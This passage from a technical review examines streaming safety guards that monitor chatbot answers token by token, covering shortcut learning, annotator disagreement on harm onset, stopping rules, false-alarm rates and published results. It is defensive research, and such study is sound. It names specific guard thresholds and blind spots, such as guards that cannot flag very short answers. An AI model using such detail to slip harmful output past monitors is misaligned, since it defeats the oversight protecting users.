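*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for harm that no single phrase reveals, such as bad advice in a supportive tone. It compresses the activations of one layer into 128 numbers and computes three scores from them, with only 387 trainable parameters. The first score, $f_t$, estimates whether harm will begin within the next few tokens, and learns this from the harmful passages marked in FineHarm. The second, $c_t$, measures evidence that the answer is supportive or cautious. The third, $r_t$, compares the current activations with those for the request. Its training uses safe and unsafe answers to the same request and penalises the monitor unless the unsafe one scores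 higher by a margin. The monitor combines them as

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$$

and smooths the result over time.

The main tests measure AUROC, the chance that a random harmful answer scores higher than a random harmless one.

| Monitor | DiaSafety (conversations) | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| $f_t$ only | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| $f_t$ and $c_t$ | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| All three scores | 0.714 | 0.858 |
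| Qwen3Guard-Stream (4 billion) | 0.683 | 0.822 |

Most of the gain on advice comes from recognising supportive answers, and the score trained on pairs adds 0.015 on both sets. The margins of error for AERIC and Qwen3Guard-Stream overlap. These scores come from the end of each answer, so they don't measure early detection.

*AERIC* reports that its monitor raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 64% of requests when Qwen3-8B answered 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Qwen3Guard-Stream did so for 11%. The two thresholds aren't comparable, because AERIC's allows false alarms on up to 10% of safe examples in a separate calibration set, while Qwen3Guard-Stream uses its normal setting. Nearly nine in ten of AERIC's alarms came within the first eight tokens. At that point in the bank answer, the chatbot hasn't finished restating the request. An alarm that early could reflect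 a prediction about the answer or a judgment about the request. Some of the answers may also have been refusals, which the test doesn't separate from harmful answers.

### Guards that judge the request

Guards trained on final labels fail mainly by judging the request and ignoring the answer. Existing data make this easy because almost all the harmful answers respond to harmful requests. The share is 98.8% in FineHarm and 99.7% in the WildGuard data that Xuan and colleagues used, where only 27 harmful answers respond to safe requests.

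A guard that flagged every answer to a harmful request in FineHarm would miss 1.2% of the harmful answers and flag 37.5% of the harmless ones. When Li and colleagues ran their ordinary 7-billion-parameter classifier on answers as they grew, it missed 1.6% and flagged 36.8%. The classifier may therefore have been judging the request rather than the answer. The match may also be a coincidence, because their description of the classifier's input mentions only the response. But answers often begin by restating the request, so the classifier could have inferred it.

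The WildGuard data pair harmful requests with more refusals and other safe replies (12,946) than harmful answers (8,356), so a guard trained on them should learn not to judge by the request alone. But a refusal usually shows in its first few words, so the guard can learn to combine the request with those words and ignore everything after them.

*HaloGuard 2.0* tests for the shortcut with 332 matched pairs. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. A guard handles the pair correctly if it flags only the harmful answer. The version trained on the first corpus, in which almost every harmful answer is harmful from the first token, produced these results:

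| Answers flagged | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful one | 46 | 13.9% |
| Both | 152 | 45.8% |
| Neither | 134 | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0 | 0% |

The guard flagged 60% of the harmful answers and 46% of the safe ones. If its verdicts on the two answers in a pair were unrelated, it would flag both in about 27% of pairs and neither in about 22%. The actual shares are much higher, so the verdicts must depend largely on something the two answers have in common. That is most likely the request, although the answers probably also share a topic and some vocabulary.

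The timing supports this explanation. The guard's median first alarm on the harmful answers came 40 tokens before the onset. If the onset in the bank answer is the false claim, an alarm 40 tokens earlier would come at the start of sentence 5, before the chatbot has announced a draft. A guard that forecast well might also raise early alarms, but it shouldn't raise them on nearly half of the safe answers.

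After the first token of an answer, the guard has almost no input except the request, so its score at that point separates the effect of the request from the effect of the answer's vocabulary. In an intermediate version of the guard, the first-token score was 0.59 on safe answers that it later flagged and 0.24 on safe answers that it didn't. 37.4% of that version's false positives came within three tokens.

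The zero in the last row suggests that the guard does use the answer, but far too little. If its verdicts did not depend on the answers and differed within a pair only by chance, about half of the 46 pairs with different verdicts should have come out backwards. *HaloGuard 2.0* also takes the zero as evidence that the guard relies on the request, arguing that a guard that read the answers would sometimes get a pair backwards. That inference seems wrong, because a perfect guard would read the answers and never get a pair backwards.

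### Training on matched pairs

To correct the shortcut, the developers collected the first guard's errors on their own development data and on six public benchmarks. They discarded cases where the benchmark's label was wrong or reflected a different policy, and sorted the rest into types, including false alarms caused by the request, harmless uses of alarming words ("crack" as a pastry), and answers that first refuse and then comply. They generated the second corpus of 106,043 answers from examples of each type.

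Every safe answer in the dataset is paired with an unsafe answer to the same request, similar in wording and length. The two differ only in whether they give harmful help. In an earlier attempt, the developers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without including any unsafe counterparts. The false positive rate halved, but the share of harmful answers the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it had learned to treat whole topics as safe.

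The same model also has to write both answers in a matched pair. When different models wrote them, the guard's score on matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on the benchmarks improved by only 0.16. The guard had probably learned, in part, to recognise which model wrote an answer. SingProbe's training data are paired more loosely, with both harmful and safe answers to each unsafe request.

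The 88% shows how misleading a score on matched pairs can be, and scores on the 332 test pairs can mislead for a related reason: the same pipeline produced both those pairs and the second corpus. The developers set the test pairs aside before generating the corpus, and no request appears in both, but a guard trained on the corpus can still score well by learning patterns specific to the pipeline. The first guard's 13.9%, by contrast, may understate how well it handles more familiar kinds of answer, because every harmful answer in the test begins safely, while almost none of those in its training data did.

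The benchmarks are a more independent check. On them, the final guard's average F1 is 83.6, up from 72.8, and it has 38% fewer false positives. The benchmarks aren't fully independent, because errors on them influenced the second corpus, although the developers removed copies and near-copies of the test answers.

Training on the second corpus alone taught the guard to read the answer but lowered its benchmark scores, so the developers averaged its parameters with those of the first guard to make the released guard. In an earlier round of this work, averaging the two equally raised F1 from 76.3 to 81.0 but lowered onset recall from 72.6% to 47.6%. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives no matched-pair score for the released guard, so it is unclear how much that guard still depends on the request.

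## Where annotators disagree about the onset

To check whether a guard or a labelling method puts the onset in the right place, researchers have to compare its onset with the one people mark, and people mark different places. Annotators who read the bank answer could disagree about whether it is harmful at all, since one might think the message too crude to fool anybody. Two who both call it harmful could still disagree about where the harm starts, if one thinks announcing a draft is already help and the other waits for the draft itself. Or they could be applying different policies, in which case marks at sentences 7 and 8 can both be correct.

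A second reading may resolve some disagreements about where the harm starts, but it can't determine which policy a provider should have. An annotator who thinks the answer is harmless can't mark an onset, so disagreement about whether an answer is harmful also affects any count of where the harm begins.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators each call 10 of 100 answers harmful, but only four answers are on both lists. They disagree about 12 answers and agree about 88, which sounds good. But if each had picked ten answers at random, they would have disagreed about only 18 on average. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that occurred, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

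$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here alpha is $1 - 12/18 = 0.33$. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the annotators disagree systematically. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends alpha for messy annotation projects because it works with more than two annotators, missing labels and different kinds of scale. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss's kappa correct for chance in a similar way.

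The gap between 88% agreement and an alpha of 0.33 is realistic. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), people relabeled texts from published studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and annotators agreed on more than 85% of labels while alpha stayed below 0.45.

Measuring agreement on passages also requires accounting for partial overlap. If one annotator highlights "stupid idiot" and another highlights only "idiot", a measure that requires identical highlights gives them the same score as two highlights at opposite ends of the text. A measure called MASI gives partial credit. It divides the number of words both annotators marked by the number either marked, which gives 1/2 here. It then multiplies the result by 1 if the two sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, and by 1/3 if they only partly overlap. The two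 highlights therefore score 1/3, and the remaining 2/3 can be used as the size of the disagreement when calculating alpha.

Overlap is less suitable for onsets. If everything from the onset onward counts as harmful, a mark at sentence 7 of the bank answer covers four sentences and a mark at sentence 8 covers three, so MASI gives 0.50. If the harmful part were 20 sentences longer, the same two marks would score 0.64, although the annotators would disagree just as much about where the harm starts. Counting the sentences between the marks avoids this dependence on length, and alpha also accepts numerical distances.

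### Agreement on short comments

Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, measured agreement on whether a text is toxic and which words make it so. They hired six undergraduates in computer science and data science, chose them from different backgrounds, and trained them in three rounds. The students labelled about 11,500 short texts from five existing collections, including *HateXplain*. They first named the social group each text was about, then judged whether the text was toxic, and finally marked the toxic words. Only three of the six were still available for the last step. When a student thought an earlier label was wrong, all the available students relabelled the text and the majority decided.

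Annotator agreement (alpha) was 0.66 for the social group, 0.56 for toxicity and 0.55 for the toxic words. The last two figures aren't comparable, because the one for words uses MASI, comes from half as many annotators, and covers only texts that the students had already judged toxic. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that finding the harm is as easy as recognising it.

The marking was also fairly easy. The average span was 1.91 words and the median was one word. In a third of the toxic texts, the students marked the whole sentence, so they didn't have to decide where in it the harm begins. The average presumably leaves these texts out, since the longest span it covers has 11 words.

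*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) found lower agreement on whether comments are toxic. Three annotators per language judged about 2,900 comments in context, taken from Reddit threads in six languages. Fleiss's kappa ranged from 0.32 for German and Dutch to 0.60 for Turkish. Experts annotated the English and Dutch comments, and students annotated the rest. The experts agreed no better (0.35 for English and 0.32 for Dutch), but they judged different comments from the students, so this isn't a clean test of expertise.

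Schouten and colleagues suspect that agreement would be higher for whole threads, because annotators may agree that a thread contains something toxic but disagree about which comment it is. Annotators could easily disagree in the same way about which sentence makes a chatbot's answer harmful.

They also asked why their annotators disagreed. For 47 English comments, the annotators reviewed their own answers alongside everyone else's, corrected mistakes and sorted what remained by cause:

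- An **error** is a mistake by at least one annotator.
- An **orthogonal** disagreement is one in name only, because all the answers are correct.
- A **conditional** disagreement follows from an earlier one.
- A **subjective** disagreement comes from different but defensible readings.
- A **disjunct** disagreement fits none of these, usually because an annotator rejects another's reading.

Annotators had an orthogonal disagreement about one comment on the earthquake in Turkey. One recorded a claim about harm to Muslim Turks and the others recorded criticism of President Erdoğan or his government, but the comment contained all of these.

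The table gives comment counts, calculated from the published percentages, for two of the questions and for the implied claim as a whole. Disagreements with several causes appear in the lowest row that applies. None of these were conditional.

| Cause | Whom the comment is about | What kind of claim it makes | The claim as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disagreement | 32 | 18 | 2 |
| Error | 3 | 5 | 3 |
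| Orthogonal | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| Subjective | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| Disjunct | 1 | 6 | 10 |

The annotators gave identical answers about the whole claim for only two of the 47 comments. For another 18, the differences disappeared once they corrected errors and accepted each other's answers. That left 27 real disagreements, and in 17 of those they thought the other reading was defensible. They were judging their own work, though, and may have been generous. The comments were relatively clear cases, because the annotators had already agreed that each was potentially toxic and implied something.

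The same causes could explain disagreements about the onset. An annotator who skims past the false claim in the bank answer makes an error. If two annotators disagree about the onset because one considers the whole answer harmless, their disagreement is conditional. Whether announcing a draft already counts as help is subjective.

TRuST and ToxiREX consist mostly of short comments that people wrote online, though TRuST also includes some machine-written statements. Annotators have much more room to disagree about where the harm begins in a 30-sentence answer that moves slowly from background to instructions than in a one-word insult.

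### Agreement on chatbot answers

There seems to be no published figure for how well people agree on where harm begins in long chatbot answers. There are figures for agreement on whether a whole answer is harmful, and some are high. In *Code Red!* (2025), three of the researchers discussed the definitions and some examples, then graded 1,000 answers to programming requests and reached an alpha of 0.95. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.799 for ratings of how harmful answers were. For individual chatbots, alpha ranged from 0.818 for GPT-4o to 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. If nearly all of Claude's answers were harmless, that would lower its alpha, as in the example with 100 answers.

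Annotators agree less on cases chosen for their difficulty. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected requests that a strong guard had misclassified, and its annotators reached a kappa of 0.55 on whether the requests were harmful.

Answers that are difficult to label are often the ones in which the onset matters most. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two annotators generally agreed, but they sometimes differed when the model declined to help and then supplied harmful content anyway, or when it promised a more proper version of a text and delivered one that was still harmful. One annotator also didn't know some of the obscure slurs, which a glossary could fix. The labellers in *Code Red!* sometimes missed a short warning inside a long answer, which is the kind of turn annotators have to notice to find an onset.

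The nearest thing to evidence on onsets is a remark in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* that annotators' agreement on individual tokens was low. Qwen3Guard's developers therefore asked annotators to mark the earliest unsafe sentence instead. They then removed answers with inconsistent annotations, which left 813 ordinary answers and 569 that included the model's reasoning. The share they removed would have been a rough measure of disagreement, but the report's account of the test gives only the number that remained.

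Even high agreement on those 813 answers could be largely due to chance. The marked sentence comes first in 91% of them, so two annotators who each chose the first sentence 91% of the time, without reading the answer, would agree on at least 83%.

Removing answers that annotators labeled inconsistently makes a test cleaner but also easier. *NExT-Guard* similarly tests timing on answers whose unsafe passages were easy to find. Timing scores on such tests therefore measure how well a guard does on answers where people agree about the onset, and could overstate how well it does on the others.

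### What dataset builders do with disagreement

Instead of removing disputed answers, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives many of them the "controversial" label, for answers whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. People rarely assigned this label, so the developers produced more of them automatically:

1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On one half, they trained a strict and a loose model, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
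3. Both models labelled the other half, and the cases on which they disagreed became controversial.
4. The halves then swapped roles.

In a preliminary experiment, doubling the safe examples made a model more permissive, but in the description of the final procedure, the strict model is trained on extra safe examples. These accounts are inconsistent, so one of them is probably a mistake.

The guard that reads finished text can treat controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), so a provider can choose a policy without retraining it. The choice greatly affects its F1 score on requests. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the public Aegis test set, but 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation set. For answers, the two modes differed by at most 6.3 points on each of the seven English test sets. Policy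 disagreements may therefore be a smaller problem for answers, at least in existing benchmarks.

However, the two models learned from the same labels and differ only in their mix of examples. Cases where they disagree are near the boundary between safe and unsafe, but people don't necessarily disagree about those cases. If the labels consistently reflect one side of a real dispute, both models will learn that side and agree. Each label also covers the whole answer, so it can't show that annotators agree about the harm but disagree about where it starts.

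Yu and colleagues use the "uncertain" label for a different problem, marking only prefixes whose evidence is still incomplete. Two annotators could agree that the opening of the bank answer is uncertain, and both could change their label to unsafe two sentences later. More text can resolve this kind of uncertainty, while a controversial answer may remain controversial even when complete. Yu and colleagues can also treat uncertain prefixes as safe, which should reduce false positives but delay stops.

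Other builders leave disputed answers out. *HaloGuard 2.0* does this when its two judges disagree, and the *SingProbe Technical Report* describes discarding examples when language models can't agree on whether they are safe. The guard then trains on fewer borderline cases, but keeping them with one arbitrary label could be worse, since the guard would learn that label as if it were certain.

*HaloGuard 2.0* also gives a rare estimate of how much disagreement ends up in benchmark scores. The developers reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors by an intermediate version of their guard. They attributed 66.6% to the guard, 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some errors having two causes. By this count, about a third of the errors were not due to the guard.

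The developers judged each case against their own policy, which gave them considerable room to excuse their guard's errors. They also reviewed only cases where the guard and the benchmark disagreed, so the figures can't show the overall rate of wrong labels. When both made the same mistake, the case counted as a success and nobody checked it. The review also covered only whether answers were harmful, not when they became harmful, so a guard could match every benchmark label and still stop each harmful answer at a point that annotators would dispute.

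### Combining three marks

Suppose three annotators mark the onset of the bank answer at sentences 5, 7 and 8. Most training and timing tests need one onset, so somebody has to combine the marks. The choice affects how the timing of any guard looks, including one that stops at sentence 6:

| Rule | Onset | Guard that stops at sentence 6 | Guard that stops at sentence 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest mark | 5 | one sentence late | three sentences late |
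| Median mark | 7 | one sentence early | one sentence late |
| Latest mark | 8 | two sentences early | exactly on the onset |

The guard that stops at sentence 6 is late if the onset is set at the earliest mark, but early if it is set at the median or latest mark. It is closer to the onset than the other guard under the earliest mark, equally close under the median, and farther away under the latest. A benchmark that doesn't state its rule can therefore favor guards that stop earlier or later without anyone having decided which is better.

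Using the earliest mark makes sense when a single harmful sentence could do great damage, but it lets one careless annotator place the onset too early. If each annotator has a 5% chance of wrongly marking the first sentence, the earliest of three marks will be wrong in this way 14% of the time and the earliest of ten 40% of the time, so adding annotators makes the label worse. Using the latest mark likewise lets one annotator place the onset too late. The median of three marks wrongly falls on the first sentence less than 1% of the time, because two annotators would have to make the same mistake.

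With an odd number of annotators, the median is also the first sentence at which a majority considers the text so far harmful. An annotator who thinks the answer is harmless can be treated as marking a point after the last sentence. If two of three annotators think so, the median also falls after the last sentence and the answer counts as safe, as in a majority vote. The average has no such meaning. For marks at sentences 5, 7 and 8 it is 6.67, which becomes 7 if rounded up and 6 if rounded down, although nobody marked sentence 6.

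None of these rules can resolve a disagreement about policy. The annotator who chose sentence 5 may be applying a policy against agreeing to help with fraud, while the other two apply policies against impersonation and against stealing passwords. In that case, the median happens to match the impersonation policy and is wrong for a provider that has either of the others. Such a provider should give all three annotators the same policy and ask them again.

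### One onset or a distribution

The alternative is to keep all the marks. If annotator $i$ of $n$ puts the onset at sentence $o_i$, the share who consider the text harmful by the end of sentence $t$ is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : o_i \le t\,\}.$$

For the bank answer, $F$ is 0 up to sentence 4, 1/3 at sentences 5 and 6, 2/3 at sentence 7, and 1 from sentence 8 onwards. A guard can learn these values as targets, as StreamGuard learns risk scores, but they don't measure future risk. At sentence 6, the invented future risk was 0.93 because the answer will almost certainly end in fraud, but $F$ is only 1/3 because one annotator in three thinks the text is already harmful.

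Keeping the marks lets a provider choose the rule later. Suppose each sentence by which a stop comes before an annotator's mark costs $a$, and each sentence by which it comes after costs $b$. The total cost is lowest at the first sentence where

$$F(t) \ge \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If stopping late and stopping early are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2 and the best stop is sentence 7, the median. If stopping late is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/4 and the best stop is sentence 5. If stopping early is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 3/4 and the best stop is sentence 8. A provider worried about weapons instructions and one worried about interrupting a novelist can therefore use the same three marks, but a stored median gives the best stop only when the two errors are equally bad.

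Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, give a more basic reason to keep them. They argue that toxic comments may have no single correct label, and that the share of raters who call a comment toxic may be the likelihood that it is toxic. But they distinguish disagreement that shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time from disagreement that remains. Only the second kind belongs in a distribution of onsets. If one of the three annotators had marked sentence 5 by accident, $F(5) = 1/3$ would reflect that mistake instead of a real difference of opinion.

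A review like the one for ToxiREX can remove many slips before anyone computes $F$, but it takes time, as does hiring enough annotators. With three annotators, the share at any sentence can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and its standard error can be as large as 0.29. With ten, the standard error can still be 0.16. For a large training set, using the median mark under one stated policy is probably the better use of the money, perhaps with less weight on the sentences between the earliest and latest marks.

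Test sets are smaller, and their builders often collect several marks anyway. Publishing those marks would let researchers distinguish a stop that every annotator would call early (sentence 3) or late (sentence 10) from one within the range of human disagreement (sentence 6). Recording who made each mark would also help. An annotator who marks the announcement of a draft in every fraudulent answer is probably applying a stricter policy, and pooling all the marks would hide that.

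## Stopping early without stopping harmless answers

A guard only scores each prefix, so someone has to decide which scores should end the answer, even when annotators agree on where the harm begins. A more sensitive rule can stop the bank answer before the password request, but it also cuts off more harmless answers. Comparing guards therefore requires measuring both how soon they stop harmful answers and how often they stop harmless ones.

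### Timing scores

Yu and colleagues measure timing in sentences. Let $s_i$ be the sentence at which the guard first flags harmful answer $i$. Detection within $k$ sentences is the share of the $N$ harmful answers flagged by then:

$$\text{Detection@}k = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : s_i \le k\,\}.$$

The mean first detection sentence is the average of $s_i$. It depends on how we treat answers that the guard never flags. If we leave them out, a guard that finds only the obvious cases looks fast.

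Yu and colleagues report the streaming false positive rate, which is the share of harmless answers that the guard flags at any prefix. This is stricter than judging only the finished text, because a flag at sentence 4 stops the answer even if the guard would have cleared it at sentence 5.

Kavumba and colleagues instead judge each stop as on time, late or missed. They set the deadline at the end of the sentence that annotators marked as the first unsafe one, because the annotations don't identify the token where the harm begins and the marked sentence usually opens with neutral words.

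If annotators mark sentence 7 of the bank answer, the two methods give these results:

| First flag | Detected within two sentences? | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 (restates the request) | yes | on time |
| Sentence 7 (makes the false claim) | no | on time |
| Sentence 9 (adds urgency) | no | late |
| Never | no | missed |

A guard that flags sentence 1 gets the best possible score on both measures, although nothing harmful has appeared yet. On detection within two sentences, it even scores higher than a guard that stops exactly at the false claim.

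Another common measure is the share of an answer that the guard has read when it stops the answer, which depends heavily on the answer's length. Yu and colleagues' guard, SentGuard, read 26.7% of the average harmful answer in BeaverTails, a public test set, but only 4.7% in WildGuardTest. It saved an average of 64 tokens per answer in the first and 451 in the second. These figures imply that the answers were roughly 87 and 473 tokens long, and that SentGuard first flagged them after about 23 and 22 tokens. The share was lower in WildGuardTest because its answers were longer.

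### Stopping rules

The simplest rule stops the answer at the first token whose score $p_t$ reaches a threshold. The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* works this way. This rule reacts quickly, but a single high score is enough to end a harmless answer.

Li and colleagues count flagged tokens instead. Their rule stops the answer at the first position $t$ where

$$\#\{\,s \le t : p_s \ge \theta\,\} \ge k.$$

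The $k$ flagged tokens can be anywhere in the answer. As Li and colleagues raised $k$, precision (the share of flagged answers that were harmful) rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall (the share of harmful answers flagged) fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a small $k$ for a children's product and a larger one for customer service, where needless interruptions matter more.

Li and colleagues tuned both settings for each guard, trying values of $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.9 and of $k$ from 1 to 10. Their own guards ended up with $k = 4$ and a $\theta$ of 0.6 or 0.7. Three of the four ordinary classifiers used for comparison ended up at $\theta = 0.9$ and $k = 10$, the most tolerant combination tried. Those classifiers flagged far too many harmless answers, and a more tolerant setting might have helped. Some of the advantage of Li and colleagues' guards may therefore come from the limited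 range of settings tried.

Qwen3Guard-Stream stops a response only after two flagged tokens in a row, so a single flagged token has no effect. *HaloGuard 2.0* uses the same rule with a threshold of 0.70, but also stops at a single token that scores 0.975 or more.

Suppose five successive tokens score 0.30, 0.80, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.72. A single threshold of 0.70 stops the answer at the second token. The rule of two in a row and HaloGuard's rule both stop it at the fifth. Counting to four with the same threshold doesn't stop it yet, since only three tokens have reached 0.70. If the second token had scored 0.98, HaloGuard's rule would have stopped the answer there.

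HaloGuard chose its thresholds of 0.975 and 0.70 by trying many combinations on the same six benchmarks it reports. To measure how much this inflated its scores, the paper also chose thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half. The average F1 fell only from 83.6 to 83.3. Tuning separate thresholds for each benchmark would have inflated the average F1 by about three points, but in deployment there is no way to know which benchmark a conversation resembles.

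A rule can also score well on a benchmark while missing every harmful answer of a certain kind. The multilingual version of HaloGuard flags an answer only when three consecutive tokens score 0.675 or more, so it can never flag an answer of one or two tokens. Most test sets contain few answers this short, so missing all the harmful ones barely changes the score.

### How false alarms add up

Each check gives the guard another chance to stop a harmless answer. If every check has a probability $q$ of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

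$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.1\%$ and 500 checks, a guard that stops at the first alarm cuts off 39% of harmless answers. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces this to about $499 \times 0.001^2$, or 0.05%.

The counting rule is more sensitive to length. With $k = 4$ and the same error rate, it stops about 0.2% of 500-token harmless answers but 73% of 5,000-token ones, which contain five false alarms on average. Requiring two alarms in a row would stop about 0.5% of the 5,000-token answers. The harmless answers in Li and colleagues' dataset average only 216 words, so a setting that works there could fail on long reports or programs.

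Checking less often, such as only at the end of each sentence, also stops fewer harmless answers. A 500-token answer with 20 tokens per sentence has 25 sentence ends, and 25 independent checks, each with a 0.1% false-positive rate, stop only about 2.5% of harmless answers. However, this can delay stopping a harmful answer by up to a sentence.

Real checks are correlated, however, because neighbouring prefixes differ by only one token, and whatever misled the guard at one is usually still there at the next. Suppose the guard still flags 0.1% of harmless positions, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The alarms then come in clusters of five on average, and a 500-token answer has only about a 10% chance of containing a cluster. But four in five clusters last at least two tokens, so requiring two alarms in a row still stops about 8% of harmless answers.

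| 500 checks, 0.1% false alarms per check | Stop at the first alarm | Stop at two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 39% | 0.05% |
| Alarms in clusters of five | about 10% | about 8% |

Compared with the independent calculation, correlation makes the simple rule much better and the stricter rule much worse. A real guard's two figures probably lie between these rows, and finding out where requires testing the guard on harmless answers.

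Real false alarms also concentrate at the start of answers when a guard judges the request, as an intermediate version of *HaloGuard 2.0* seems to have done. A rule that ignores isolated spikes does little to help when the guard flags the whole answer from the start.

Waiting for confirmation also delays the stop on harmful answers, especially when the guard often misses harmful tokens. If the guard flags each harmful token with an independent probability of 90%, the first flag takes 1.1 tokens on average and two in a row take 2.3. At 30%, the first flag takes 3.3 tokens and two in a row take 14.4. Requiring a second flag therefore adds about one token when the harm is blatant and about 11 tokens, most of a sentence, when it is subtle.

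### The trade-off in detection theory

Engineers faced this problem in quality control long before chatbots existed. They wanted to notice quickly when a machine began producing faulty parts, without stopping it for nothing. Statisticians call this quickest change detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models by writing the time of the alarm as

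$$\tau = \inf\{\,t \ge 1 : W_t > b\,\},$$

where $W_t$ summarises the evidence up to time $t$. Raising the threshold $b$ makes false alarms rarer and detection slower.

A classical choice for $W_t$ is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds up how much better each observation fits the changed state than the normal one, and returns to zero whenever the total becomes negative. A long harmless opening therefore can't build up credit that later hides the harm. When observations are independent and false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

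$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D},$$

where $\gamma$ is the average number of tokens between false alarms and $D$ is the average evidence that each token provides after the change. Making false alarms ten times rarer costs $2.3/D$ more tokens. That is about two tokens if each one provides a full unit of evidence ($D = 1$), but 23 if harmful text closely resembles harmless text ($D = 0.1$).

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses this theory to find where in an answer a model starts making things up. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM detector with a learned measure of evidence took 11 to 13 tokens, and a linear detector that judged each token separately took 31. These delays cover only the onsets that the detectors caught. The numbers may not carry over from invented facts to harmful instructions, but every detector had the same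 false alarm rate, which is not the case in most tests of streaming guards.

The classical guarantees don't transfer easily to text. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the CUSUM rule to spot manipulated requests and warns that successive tokens depend strongly on each other, which violates the theory's usual assumptions. Its detector therefore has no guaranteed delay or false alarm rate.

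A different kind of test can limit the total risk of a false alarm without assuming independence. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes one for monitoring a system over many separate tasks. The test keeps a running score $M_t$ that starts at 1, rises after each bad outcome and falls after each good one. If the probability of a bad outcome never exceeds a known limit $p_0$, whatever happened before, Ville's inequality gives

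$$P\big(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}\big) \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 1\%$, at most 1% of normal runs ever cause an alarm.

Applying this to tokens is difficult because $p_0$ has to hold after every possible history. In the example with clusters, a false alarm is followed by another 80% of the time, so $p_0$ would have to be at least 0.8 even though the overall rate is 0.1%. Four alarms in five tokens would then count as normal, and the test would detect very little. The method suits whole conversations better, but there it limits false alarms across the stream of conversations and gives no guarantee about which harmless answers get cut off.

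### When harmful answers are rare

A guard with a low false positive rate can still be wrong most of the time it stops an answer. Suppose 0.1% of answers are harmful, and the guard catches 95% of them and stops 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 answers:

| | Answers | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 stopped answers are harmful, a precision of about 9%. For half of the stops to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

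This is hard to see in benchmarks because so many of their answers are harmful. In the six used for *HaloGuard 2.0*, about 48% are. The guard flags 80.5% of the harmful answers and 14.3% of the harmless ones, so 84% of the answers it flags are harmful. If only 0.1% of answers were harmful and the guard's error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to 0.6%. It would probably be much higher in practice, since many of the harmless answers in these benchmarks concern dangerous subjects and most ordinary conversations don't.

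A second check can greatly improve precision if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second guard with the same error rates as the one in the table checked every flagged answer, and its errors were independent of the first guard's, the two together would catch 90% of harmful answers and stop only 0.01% of harmless ones. About 90% of stops would then be correct. Checking neighbouring tokens with the same guard helps much less, because its errors on them tend to occur together.

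The 2026 system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic uses this approach. Its probe can be sensitive because it doesn't make the final decision. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system refuses about 0.05% of queries, so roughly 99 in 100 of the exchanges the probe flags use extra computation but aren't interrupted.

### What the guards achieved

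Li and colleagues' guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, reached a macro F1 above 0.95 and stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. It stopped about half of them within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. The guard has to follow a harmless answer to the end before passing it, so the F1 score doesn't come from reading only 18% of every answer.

The harmful answers in their dataset average about 416 words and 21 sentences, so 18% is roughly 75 words or four sentences. Whether that is early depends on where the harm starts, which the percentage doesn't show. Stopping the bank answer at 18% would cut it off during the caveat, but if an answer was harmful from its first word, the reader would already have seen several harmful sentences.

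SentGuard catches 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences, with a streaming false positive rate of 7.41%. Both figures are averages over five test sets, and so are these figures for its rivals, calculated from the results that Yu and colleagues give for each set:

| Guard | Harmful answers flagged within two sentences | Harmless answers flagged at any prefix |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard (4 billion parameters) | 90.5% | 7.4% |
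| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8 billion) | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard for finished answers (8 billion) | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, without special training | 66.3% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, without special training | 53.6% | 9.0% |

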